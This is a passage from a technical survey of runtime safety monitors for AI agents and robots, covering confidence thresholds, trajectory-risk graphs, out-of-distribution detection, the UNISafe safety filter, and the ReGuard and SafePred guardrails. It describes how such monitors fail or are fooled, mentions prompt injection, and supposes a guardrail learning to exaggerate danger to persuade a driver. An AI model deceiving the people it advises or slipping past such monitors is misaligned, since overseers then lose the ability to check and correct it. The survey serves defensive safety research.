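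Suppose the robot has three alternatives. Two are to look inside the kettle, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third is to switch it on, with a confidence of 0.95. Looking inside scores 0.50 and switching on scores 0.32, so the robot looks inside.

The table gives success rates on 140 tasks in ALFWorld and 140 in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
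| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Majority vote among six samples at each step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in memory, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection, doubts not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Simple voting, which uses no stated confidence, achieved more than half of the improvement. In ALFWorld, most of the rest came from reflection. In WebShop, reflection alone did only slightly better than voting, and the agent gained more when it also kept its doubts in memory. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, the method raised the score of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100, with the same model as the judge.

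In ALFWorld, the full method completed 20 tasks that the ordinary agent failed, but failed 5 that the ordinary agent completed. In one of those five, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk. Its confidence fell just below the threshold, and its reflection raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil. The agent then went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a mistake. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which an agent that is rightly unsure invents a reason its plan will work, then carries out the plan with high confidence. Confidence often rose more during reflection in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs had started with high confidence. A filter that treats rising confidence as a sign that the problem is solved would pass some of these plans.

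The confidence threshold strongly affects how much computation goes into reflection. In one set of ALFWorld runs, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 35% to 77%, and the success rate rose from 87.1% to 92.1%. At 0.95, the success rate fell to 90.0%. A low threshold might miss many first errors, because the ALFWorld agents Lin and colleagues tested had an average confidence of about 0.85 when they made their first error.

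A fixed threshold also ignores what is at stake. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to step in should depend on

expected value if someone intervenes − expected value if the agent continues

A robot may be as likely to fail at opening a cupboard as at pouring boiling water. A mistake with the cupboard is easy to reverse, so stopping to ask is worth much more before pouring the water. Researchers have no standard way to estimate this difference in value yet, and a filter that only predicts failure doesn't account for it.

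### Repetition, stagnation and conflicting feedback

An agent's behaviour can reveal a problem even when its stated confidence is high. If the robot has pressed the kettle's switch three times and the temperature sensor still reads 18°C, something is wrong, even if the model assigns high confidence to pressing it again.

In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a method called RUPA around such patterns. In the failed trajectories they examined, the riskiest steps occurred throughout the run, not mainly near the end. Those steps scored very high for repetition and stagnation, and many conflicted with feedback from the environment.

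RUPA treats a trajectory as a graph. Each message, tool call and observation is a node, and links connect the current step to earlier ones that it repeats, continues or offers an alternative to, or whose feedback signals a failure. Another check compares the step with the original goal. Risk passes along each link with a weight of

reliability of the link type × strength of the link × 0.8^(age − 1)

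where age is how many steps back the link goes. Repetition has a base strength of 0.95, feedback 0.85, and simply being the previous step 0.35. Leaving reliability aside, a repeated action from five steps ago therefore counts for slightly more (0.39) than an unrelated action from one step ago. RUPA adds this inherited risk to the uncertainty of the current step, which it takes from the token probabilities.

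Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on customer-service conversations (τ²-bench), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and general assistant questions (GAIA). The table gives the average AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Model | Token probability alone | Best earlier method | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |
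| Gemma 4 31B | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.464 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, though not the best score on every benchmark. Its gains were modest, and scores depended far more on the model than on the method. With GPT-OSS-120B, even RUPA was not much better than guessing. The links seem to contain real information, because replacing them with random ones lowered MiniMax's average from 0.718 to 0.681. RUPA also detected failures earlier than the other methods when given only the first part of a run.

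Ma and colleagues then used RUPA as a filter. The agent proposed several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest estimated risk. On Terminal-Bench 2, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% with random choice to 21.3%, compared with 15.0% for the best competing method. MiniMax improved less, from 22.5% to 27.0%.

A filter that penalizes repetition could interrupt an agent that should be repeating itself, such as a robot that keeps checking the temperature of water until it boils.

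### Claims inherited from other agents

In a team of agents, one agent may rely on a false report from another. For example, one agent inspects the kitchen and wrongly reports a teapot, and another plans how to fetch it. The planner can be quite confident because its plan follows from the report.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, add the sender's risk to the recipient's:

r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π(1 − αₚrₚ)

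Here u is the recipient's own uncertainty, rₚ is the risk attached to each incoming message, and αₚ is the chance that the recipient accepts that message if it is wrong. If the planner's own uncertainty is 5% and the report has a 40% risk of being wrong, the plan's risk is 39% when the planner would accept a wrong report 90% of the time, and 13% when it would accept one only 20% of the time.

On mathematics, medical and coding questions, the formula improved AUROC by an average of 6.1% compared with using the recipient's uncertainty alone. A measure of how useful the scores are for discarding bad answers rose by 47.6%, though from a low base. The method relies on the recipient's report of how much it accepted each message. It also treats errors in different messages as independent, which is doubtful when two agents have read the same faulty description of the kitchen.

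In this formula, a riskier message can never lower the recipient's risk. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead train a model to estimate the effect of each exchange separately for a correct sender and a mistaken one. The model can therefore recognize when a recipient corrected the sender's error or overruled a sender that was right. This raised AUROC on final answers by about 0.05 on average. But the model needs the recipient's reply to score an exchange, and the researchers apply it only to completed runs. Both studies used small open models that answered questions, so neither tested whether a warning would have stopped a team of agents from acting on a false claim.

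## Detecting unfamiliar situations and falling back to a safe action

A robot carrying boiling water can't undo a spill, so its filter has to react before anything visibly goes wrong. One approach is to check whether the present situation resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the robot needs a safe fallback action. Stopping isn't always safe, because a robot that freezes while tilting a full kettle will keep pouring.

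### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

Most OOD detectors turn an input x into a single number and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The table lists the four main kinds.

| Score | Formula | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | highest p_c(x) over all classes c | An unfamiliar input gets a confident answer |
| Distance to training data | lowest (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) over all classes c | The encoder gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar numbers |
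| Density | p(x) | An unfamiliar input falls where familiar ones are common |
| Ensemble disagreement | H(average of the p_k) − average of the H(p_k) | Every member makes the same mistake |

Here p_c(x) is the classifier's probability for class c, and e(x) is the encoder's list of numbers for the input. μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how the lists vary. A generative model supplies the density p(x). In the last row, p_k is the prediction of ensemble member k, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is.

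Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested all four approaches, mostly on images. For 14 image classifiers, they set the thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images. Detectors based on confidence also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Confidence can be low on familiar images too. For example, a photo of a kettle next to a mug may get a low score because both labels fit.

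In one test of distance-based detection, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. Training had never required the encoder to separate dogs from cats, and the AUROC for detecting the dogs as unfamiliar was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even an encoder that captures the relevant difference may do so in only a few of its many dimensions. Using only the most useful dimensions improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding them required examples of the unfamiliar images. Using the best dimensions for one kind of unfamiliar image also made other kinds harder to detect.

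To judge whether an input is unfamiliar, a detector needs the ratio of the input's densities under familiar and unfamiliar data. A model of familiar data provides only one of these, so density alone is unreliable. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of −3 has a very low density under the familiar distribution, yet it is about 3,000 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. An input of 1.5 has a density about 30 times as high under the familiar distribution, but is 2.7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists several earlier studies that also found density unreliable, and proposes a statistical test on a transformed version of the input instead.

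Ensemble disagreement is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the models' individual predictions. Suppose ten models predict whether a wet cup will slip. If all ten give a 50% chance, both entropies are 0.69, so the disagreement is 0 and all of the predicted uncertainty is randomness in the outcome. If five give a 100% chance and five give 0%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's entropy is 0. The disagreement is then 0.69, and more data would show which five are right.

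But more familiar data also makes the models agree about inputs that the data doesn't cover. Li and colleagues observed this with a Bayesian classifier, which measures the same kind of uncertainty. The classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

Detectors can do even worse outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict material properties. Across 264 settings, every detector that needed no OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

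### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula won't fix these detectors, because the information they need may be missing, as it was for the dogs.

They also tested the usual remedies. Adding an "other" class worked only for things that resembled the examples used to train that class. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%. A very large vision model trained on internet-scale data did better, but even a classifier trained on its features, with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

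In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already raised a different objection, which matters more for agents. They argue that a monitor should catch wrong outputs, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector in 54 image-classification scenarios. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images.

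A perfect out-of-distribution detector can block many correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of images, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would have blocked about four right answers for each wrong one.

The two objections sometimes conflict. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A detector based on the model's confidence scores accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset for the same task, which counts as a failure of OOD detection. By Guérin and colleagues' standard, accepting those examples was fine wherever the model's answer was right. An agent's developer should usually prefer that standard, because the agent should still make tea when a new camera makes the kitchen look slightly duller.

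*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) replies directly to Li and colleagues but mostly agrees with them. It adds that one widely used benchmark made detection look harder than it was, because its "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

OOD detection is useful in practice because models tend to get worse on unfamiliar data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, makes this argument and notes that safety authorities such as the European aviation regulator, EASA, stress the need for such monitoring. This is a good reason to use an OOD score as a warning, but not to assume that it catches errors. Guérin and colleagues found that the best detector of unfamiliar images was not always the best detector of mistakes, so a developer has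 to measure directly how well a detector catches mistakes.

### The safety value function

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use an OOD score more narrowly, to check whether a world model's prediction is reliable. Their system, UNISafe, also learns what to do when the prediction is unreliable.

The world model has three parts. An encoder turns camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and an action a. A margin function ℓ(z) is negative for visible failures, such as a spill, and positive otherwise. All three learn from recorded trajectories with the failures labelled.

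Looking for visible failures isn't enough, because a robot can be doomed before anything has spilled. The safety value function V(z) estimates the lowest margin the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as possible from now on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Setting γ slightly below 1 makes the learning stable. When γ is 1, the equation reduces to V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}.

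Suppose the robot is pouring tea and ℓ is 0.6. Tilting the kettle back leads to a state with a value of 0.3, and continuing to pour leads to one with a value of −0.4. The robot can choose the better action, so V is min{0.6, 0.3} = 0.3. A moment later, the cup is almost full and the tea already leaving the spout will overflow it. Nothing has spilled yet and ℓ is still positive, at 0.2, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.1, so V is −0.1.

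An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so the reward for serving the tea could outweigh the spill. The minimum prevents this because nothing that happens later can raise it. The approach comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that normally needs exact equations for how the system moves. UNISafe instead learns V by reinforcement learning on futures that the world model simulates.

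The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest safety value. When a task policy or a human operator proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state z′ and applies the override rule:

- If V(z′) > δ, the robot carries out the proposed action.
- If V(z′) ≤ δ, the robot carries out the fallback policy's action.

The margin δ is a small positive number, 0.1 in the main simulation.

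### The car that jumps out of danger

This filter is only as good as the simulated futures. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but none of the training trajectories enters the rectangle. When the world model simulated driving into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe position outside. A safety value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

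The state after the jump looks ordinary, so a check on the predicted state alone would probably find nothing wrong. Because the jump itself is unusual, UNISafe scores the transition, meaning the current state and the action together.

It does this with an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arm. Each network predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, as in the formula for ensemble disagreement. Seo and colleagues use Rényi entropy, which has an exact formula for combined normal distributions, so the calculation is fast.

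They then add high uncertainty to the set of failures by changing the margin function:

new margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, just as it would be if the car had crashed. The Bellman equation propagates this negative value back to earlier states, so the car learns to turn away before it reaches states where the predictions become unreliable.

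In a version of the car test with no failures in the training data, the resulting filter recognized 95% of unsafe states. A filter based on the density of the latent state alone recognized only 56%, and including the action raised that to 87%.

The benefit depends on what the training data lacks. In another test, the data contained 1,000 careful trajectories and 50 random ones. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe 82% of the time with UNISafe and 63% with LatentSafe, an otherwise similar filter that ignores uncertainty. Across all safe starting positions, the figures were 97% and 98%. With 500 random trajectories, which covered more failures, the two filters classified states equally well.

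The filter can also fail after it has taken over, for example if someone covers the camera. If even the fallback policy's action has an uncertainty above ε, UNISafe stops the robot and requests human help.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

UNISafe sets the threshold ε by conformal prediction, a way of choosing a cutoff from past data so that new data of the same kind will rarely exceed it. For the block-plucking test, the steps were:

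1. Set aside 100 trajectories that the world model did not train on.
2. For each one, find the uncertainty level that 95% of its transitions stay below.
3. Sort these 100 levels and use the 96th smallest as ε.

For a new trajectory from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its transitions fall at or below ε. The position in the sorted list is ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉, where N is the number of trajectories, α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

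This limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards, because the calibration uses no examples of hazards. A detector that gave every transition a random score would satisfy the same guarantee while missing nearly all hazards.

The choice of threshold can matter a lot. In the car test without recorded failures, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognized from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 hardly changed that share, but the filter then recognized only 85% of safe states, down from 93%. Conformal prediction happened to produce a good threshold here, but the guarantee would also have held for the higher one.

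### Results with blocks and a Jenga tower

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
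| LatentSafe (ignores uncertainty) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe roughly halved the failure rate. Compared with no filter, about two-thirds of the avoided failures became successes and the rest became unfinished tasks.

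The variant with total uncertainty doesn't separate randomness from lack of knowledge. Its failure rate was two percentage points lower, which could be chance, and it left 28% of tasks unfinished. Contact between blocks is hard to predict even with plenty of data, so a filter that treats all uncertainty as danger will often block actions that touch them. Seo and colleagues call UNISafe's own behaviour "non-conservative", which seems generous because it overrode more than a third of the actions.

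They also tried blocks of different size, weight and friction, and a second task policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The middle three columns give failure rates.

| Task policy and blocks | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe | Unfinished with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, harder blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation policy, ordinary blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
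| Imitation policy, harder blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, LatentSafe did worse than no filter. A fallback policy is also a learned model, and if it overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions, it can replace a reasonable action with a dangerous one.

A task policy trained with a penalty for uncertainty still needed the filter. It failed 63% of the time on ordinary blocks without UNISafe and 26% with it. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, but the filter enforces its threshold regardless of reward.

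The real-world test used a robot arm and a Jenga tower. The training data included 480 successful trajectories, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe but in only 8% with UNISafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter value of δ. Because the replays were all known failures, the result is little evidence of how often the filter would interrupt a good player. A person controlling the arm could still tilt and pull blocks freely, but Seo and colleagues give no rate for unnecessary interventions.

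The paper lists other limits. The statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole robot. The robot has to start in a familiar, safe state without unexpected disturbances. The world model can be wrong even about familiar transitions, and the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's actual uncertainty. The Jenga filter worked only for towers arranged much like those in the training data, though it could recognize very different ones as unfamiliar and stop.

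### When the ensemble agrees on a mistake

Later work has found cases where disagreement is a poor guide to error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated control tasks to study the type of world model that UNISafe uses. The study started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states and measured how far the predicted body positions drifted from the true ones. Disagreement began high, then quickly fell to normal levels while the error kept growing. The predictions had drifted toward familiar states, much like the car that jumped out of the rectangle. They also overestimated the reward.

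UNISafe has some protection because a single flagged transition makes the safety value negative. But if the prediction drifts gradually and no single transition exceeds ε, the filter flags nothing. Its training for the robot arm simulated up to 30 steps ahead, which is long enough for such drift to happen.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a car that crossed a slippery patch where it went 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and the car hit an obstacle. All the networks had learned from the same trajectories, none of which included the patch, so they made the same wrong prediction.

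Cao and Bansal tested filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they changed the timing of the predictions or delayed the camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

Their alternative measures the error of each prediction as the distance ‖z − ẑ‖ between the predicted latent state ẑ and the state z inferred from the camera image that follows. The filter uses recent errors to size a ball around its next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value inside it. When the world model is accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

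An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets the radius, aiming for 20% of errors to fall outside the ball. The filter keeps a number α that starts at 0.2, and lowering α enlarges the ball. Each error outside the ball lowers α by 0.04 and each error inside raises it by 0.01, so α holds steady when one error in five falls outside. A separate limit keeps the ball from growing large enough to include physically meaningless states.

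Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a real robot that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, replaying both failed and successful throws. When camera images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. When a person's recorded command suddenly jerked the dustpan, UNISafe also rescued many failed throws because the movement was unfamiliar.

Cao and Bansal's filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe. It also can't respond until an error occurs, which may be too late if the first error is the spill. Both methods rely on calibration trajectories that resemble the ones the robot will follow. Cao and Bansal warn that a filter can break this assumption by making the robot recover in ways that the calibration data doesn't include.

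*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty penalty and also trains the filter against plausible variations in the predicted next state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) looks at the encoder, which can give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent state, as with the dull steel mug. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

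### Failure detectors for robot policies

Simpler monitors predict that a robot is failing but leave the response to something else. Three such monitors use quite different signals.

| Detector | Signal | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Sudden changes of plan, and lack of progress on video | Successful runs and a description of the task |
| FAIL-Detect | An uncertainty score that leaves its normal range | No failed runs |
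| SAFE | Internal features of the robot's policy | Successful and failed runs |

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduces Sentinel. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Sentinel compares successive plans, and a large statistical distance between them suggests erratic behaviour, such as a robot that keeps switching between reaching left and right of the kettle. But a robot's plans may barely change even when it is doing the wrong thing, such as stirring an empty cup. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether video of the robot shows progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps this division between erratic behaviour and lack of progress.

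FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), detects robot failures without needing a list of every way a robot can fail. It learns a score and uses conformal prediction to set the range the score should stay within at each point in a run. In simulation, its scores had an average best balanced accuracy of about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. If both shares were 76% and one run in ten failed, the detector would raise about 8 correct alarms and 22 false ones in 100 runs. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot pause, but not if someone has to walk over each time.

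*SAFE* (2025) detects failures in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Like the probes that detect hallucinated tool calls, it reads the model's internal features and outputs a single failure score. The paper reports that it balanced accuracy and speed better than other detectors on tasks outside its training data, both in simulation and on real robots. The paper also suggests that features of success and failure are similar across tasks. If so, a detector could cover new tasks without new examples of failure, a large advantage over the text probes that lost much of their accuracy on new kinds of task.

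When one of these detectors raises an alarm, the robot still has to stop, backtrack or ask for help. UNISafe's fallback policy gives the robot an action, but requires a world model and failure labels for each setting.

Many new failure detectors for VLAs have appeared in 2026, including *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), *VLA-FAIL* (2026) and *Progress Probes P²* (2026). *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of a particular action rather than recognizing visible failures, which makes failure detection more like a safety value function.

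## Guardrails that predict the consequences of a language-model agent's actions

UNISafe and the filters that followed it evaluate a robot's action by predicting its consequences. Most guardrails for language-model agents instead classify the text of an action or the trajectory so far. That text may contain no sign of danger, because the same action, such as "steer left", can be harmless on an empty road and fatal next to a wall.

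Some harm also appears long after the action that caused it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the computer's main version of Python to get a project running. The change looks like an ordinary fix, but it breaks other services that depended on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system.

Researchers have tried two main ways of predicting the consequences of an agent's actions. One is to train a guardrail on the outcomes of simulated actions, and the other is to ask a language model to describe what will happen.

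### Failure defined by outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by the state of the world. As in UNISafe, a negative margin means failure. The margin is the car's distance from the nearest obstacle or track edge in the driving test, and the user's budget minus the cart total in the shopping test. The simulator calculates the margin, so nobody has to label text as safe or unsafe.

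ReGuard is a guardrail made by retraining a very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, with reinforcement learning. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates a version of the safety value function for each possible action. This value is the lowest safety margin the agent would reach if it took that action and then acted as safely as possible. UNISafe simulates the next state and then scores it, while ReGuard produces the score directly, without first producing an explicit prediction.

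A language model gives every possible next token a score, and normally a higher score makes the token more likely. Pandya and colleagues retrained a model so that these scores estimate safety margins instead. If the agent proposes "A", meaning "steer right", the monitor checks whether the score for "A" is positive. If it isn't, the fallback policy picks the token with the highest score. The monitor and the fallback policy are the same network, so they are trained together.

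This design cannot use the usual penalty on KL divergence, which also helps keep a retrained model from writing gibberish. The penalty would shift the scores, and zero would no longer separate safe from unsafe. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict the model to tokens that are plausible under the original model. When the guardrail has to write whole sentences, they also blend its scores with the original model's.

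### Why refusing can cause a crash

Most guardrails respond to danger by blocking the action. The car in the driving test moves at a constant 10 metres per second and can only steer, so if a guardrail blocks "steer left", the car keeps moving toward the obstacle.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm while steering can still help. Suppose the car heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres, and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. It can get past only if its distance d from the obstacle's centre satisfies

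√(d² + 12²) ≥ 12 + 10

which gives a d of at least 18.4 metres, or 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge. The car covers 5 metres between decisions. A monitor that asks only whether the next move will cause a collision stays silent until the car is about 5 metres from the edge, and by then no steering can prevent the crash.

For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor of this kind in the style of Llama Guard, with labels that recorded whether the next move ended in failure. It could respond to danger only by stopping the run. It had the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, but the cars reached the goal no more often than with no guardrail. Pandya and colleagues say it gets to "cheat", since a real car can't vanish from the road when the monitor raises an alarm.

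Adding a fallback policy to this monitor didn't improve the success rate much, because the monitor handed over control too late. The fallback policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole way.

ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents it protected. This is good evidence for training a monitor on long-term outcomes. It is weaker evidence that developers have to train the monitor and the fallback together, because no experiment paired the fallback with a separate monitor that predicted outcomes equally far ahead. Joint training is still reasonable, since the right moment to step in depends on what the fallback can do. A monitor can wait longer if the fallback is more skilled.

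### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In another driving test, each system steered for the whole run. The upper bound in the table is a filter trained the same way as ReGuard but given the exact positions. A few runs neither reached the goal nor failed.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
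| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

Specialized training mattered more than size for the models in the table, although current general models with time to reason might do much better than the ones tested. As a monitor, GPT-5 recognized only 2% of safe actions as safe, while ReGuard recognized 99%. However, ReGuard falsely accepted 44% of the actions that led to situations from which its own fallback then failed, because its scores overestimated what the fallback could do.

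In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o with no special training. The three small Llama models succeeded with four or five. In the example Pandya and colleagues illustrate, a seven-item cart cost $469.89. ReGuard reduced it to $40.94, while Llama 3.1 8B removed some cheap items first and ended at $118.98. With only eight carts, these differences are very uncertain. The test also doesn't measure whether the agent kept what the user wanted to buy, so a guardrail that removed the most important item would score just as well.

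In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver simulated by Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other, a stubborn driver, followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it scored as dangerous, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and the stubborn driver's from 26.4% to 41.6%. It advised the ordinary driver at 62% of steps and the stubborn driver at 72%.

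ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so this test mainly measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver. ReGuard's training rewarded safe outcomes and did not check whether the advice was true. A guardrail trained this way could learn to exaggerate danger if exaggeration persuaded the driver.

None of the experiments tested ReGuard separately in unfamiliar conditions. The track always had the same two obstacles in the same places, and only the car's starting position changed. ReGuard worked with three different agents without retraining, but they all drove on this track. ReGuard also has no equivalent of UNISafe's check for unfamiliar transitions, so it could give a confident score on a road unlike any in its training. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable outcomes and that each guardrail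 enforces one fixed definition of failure. A simulator can easily calculate the total in a shopping cart, but simulating everything that might follow from sending an email would be much harder.

### A language model as the world model

SafePred avoids the need for a simulator by using a general language model to make the predictions. It protects agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, the language model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It then works in three stages:

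1. It predicts what will change on the screen, and what the action will mean for the rest of the task, such as whether it can be undone.
2. It lists any policies that the predicted results would violate. Software converts the violations into a risk score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action, explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action.

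Chen and colleagues made the long-term prediction a general description rather than a step-by-step simulation, because errors would build up in a simulation and an attacker could change the situation at any point.

SafePred was tested on an agent running on GPT-4o, using the benchmarks OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm covers the agent's own mistakes as well as prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. WASP covers only prompt injections. The strongest competitor, HarmonyGuard, checks actions against policies without predicting their results. Both guardrails used Qwen3-Max, a large language model.

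| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed policies | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: obeyed policies | WASP: finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The safety prompt made the agent safer but less useful, while SafePred improved both safety and usefulness. Much of SafePred's improvement may come from the good advice it gives after rejecting an action, rather than from prediction. When Chen and colleagues asked each guardrail only to label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was only slightly more accurate than HarmonyGuard (90.6% versus 89.5%). One of SafePred's policies also treats any action that doesn't help with the task as a violation. In one case, SafePred stopped the agent from repeatedly clicking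 the same bookmark button and suggested a different menu.

There is less evidence about delayed harm. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the unprotected agent already obeyed the policies in 93.2% of them. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. The paper reports that the agent finished 35.0% of these tasks with SafePred, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. The results for the whole benchmark and for the other tasks imply that it finished 11, compared with 10 for the unprotected agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

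SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and tripled the running time, though HarmonyGuard was equally slow. A version with 8 billion parameters obeyed the policies in 94.0% of OS-Harm tasks. Its training examples came from the same benchmark, so it might do worse on other tasks.

### Training the forecast to be useful

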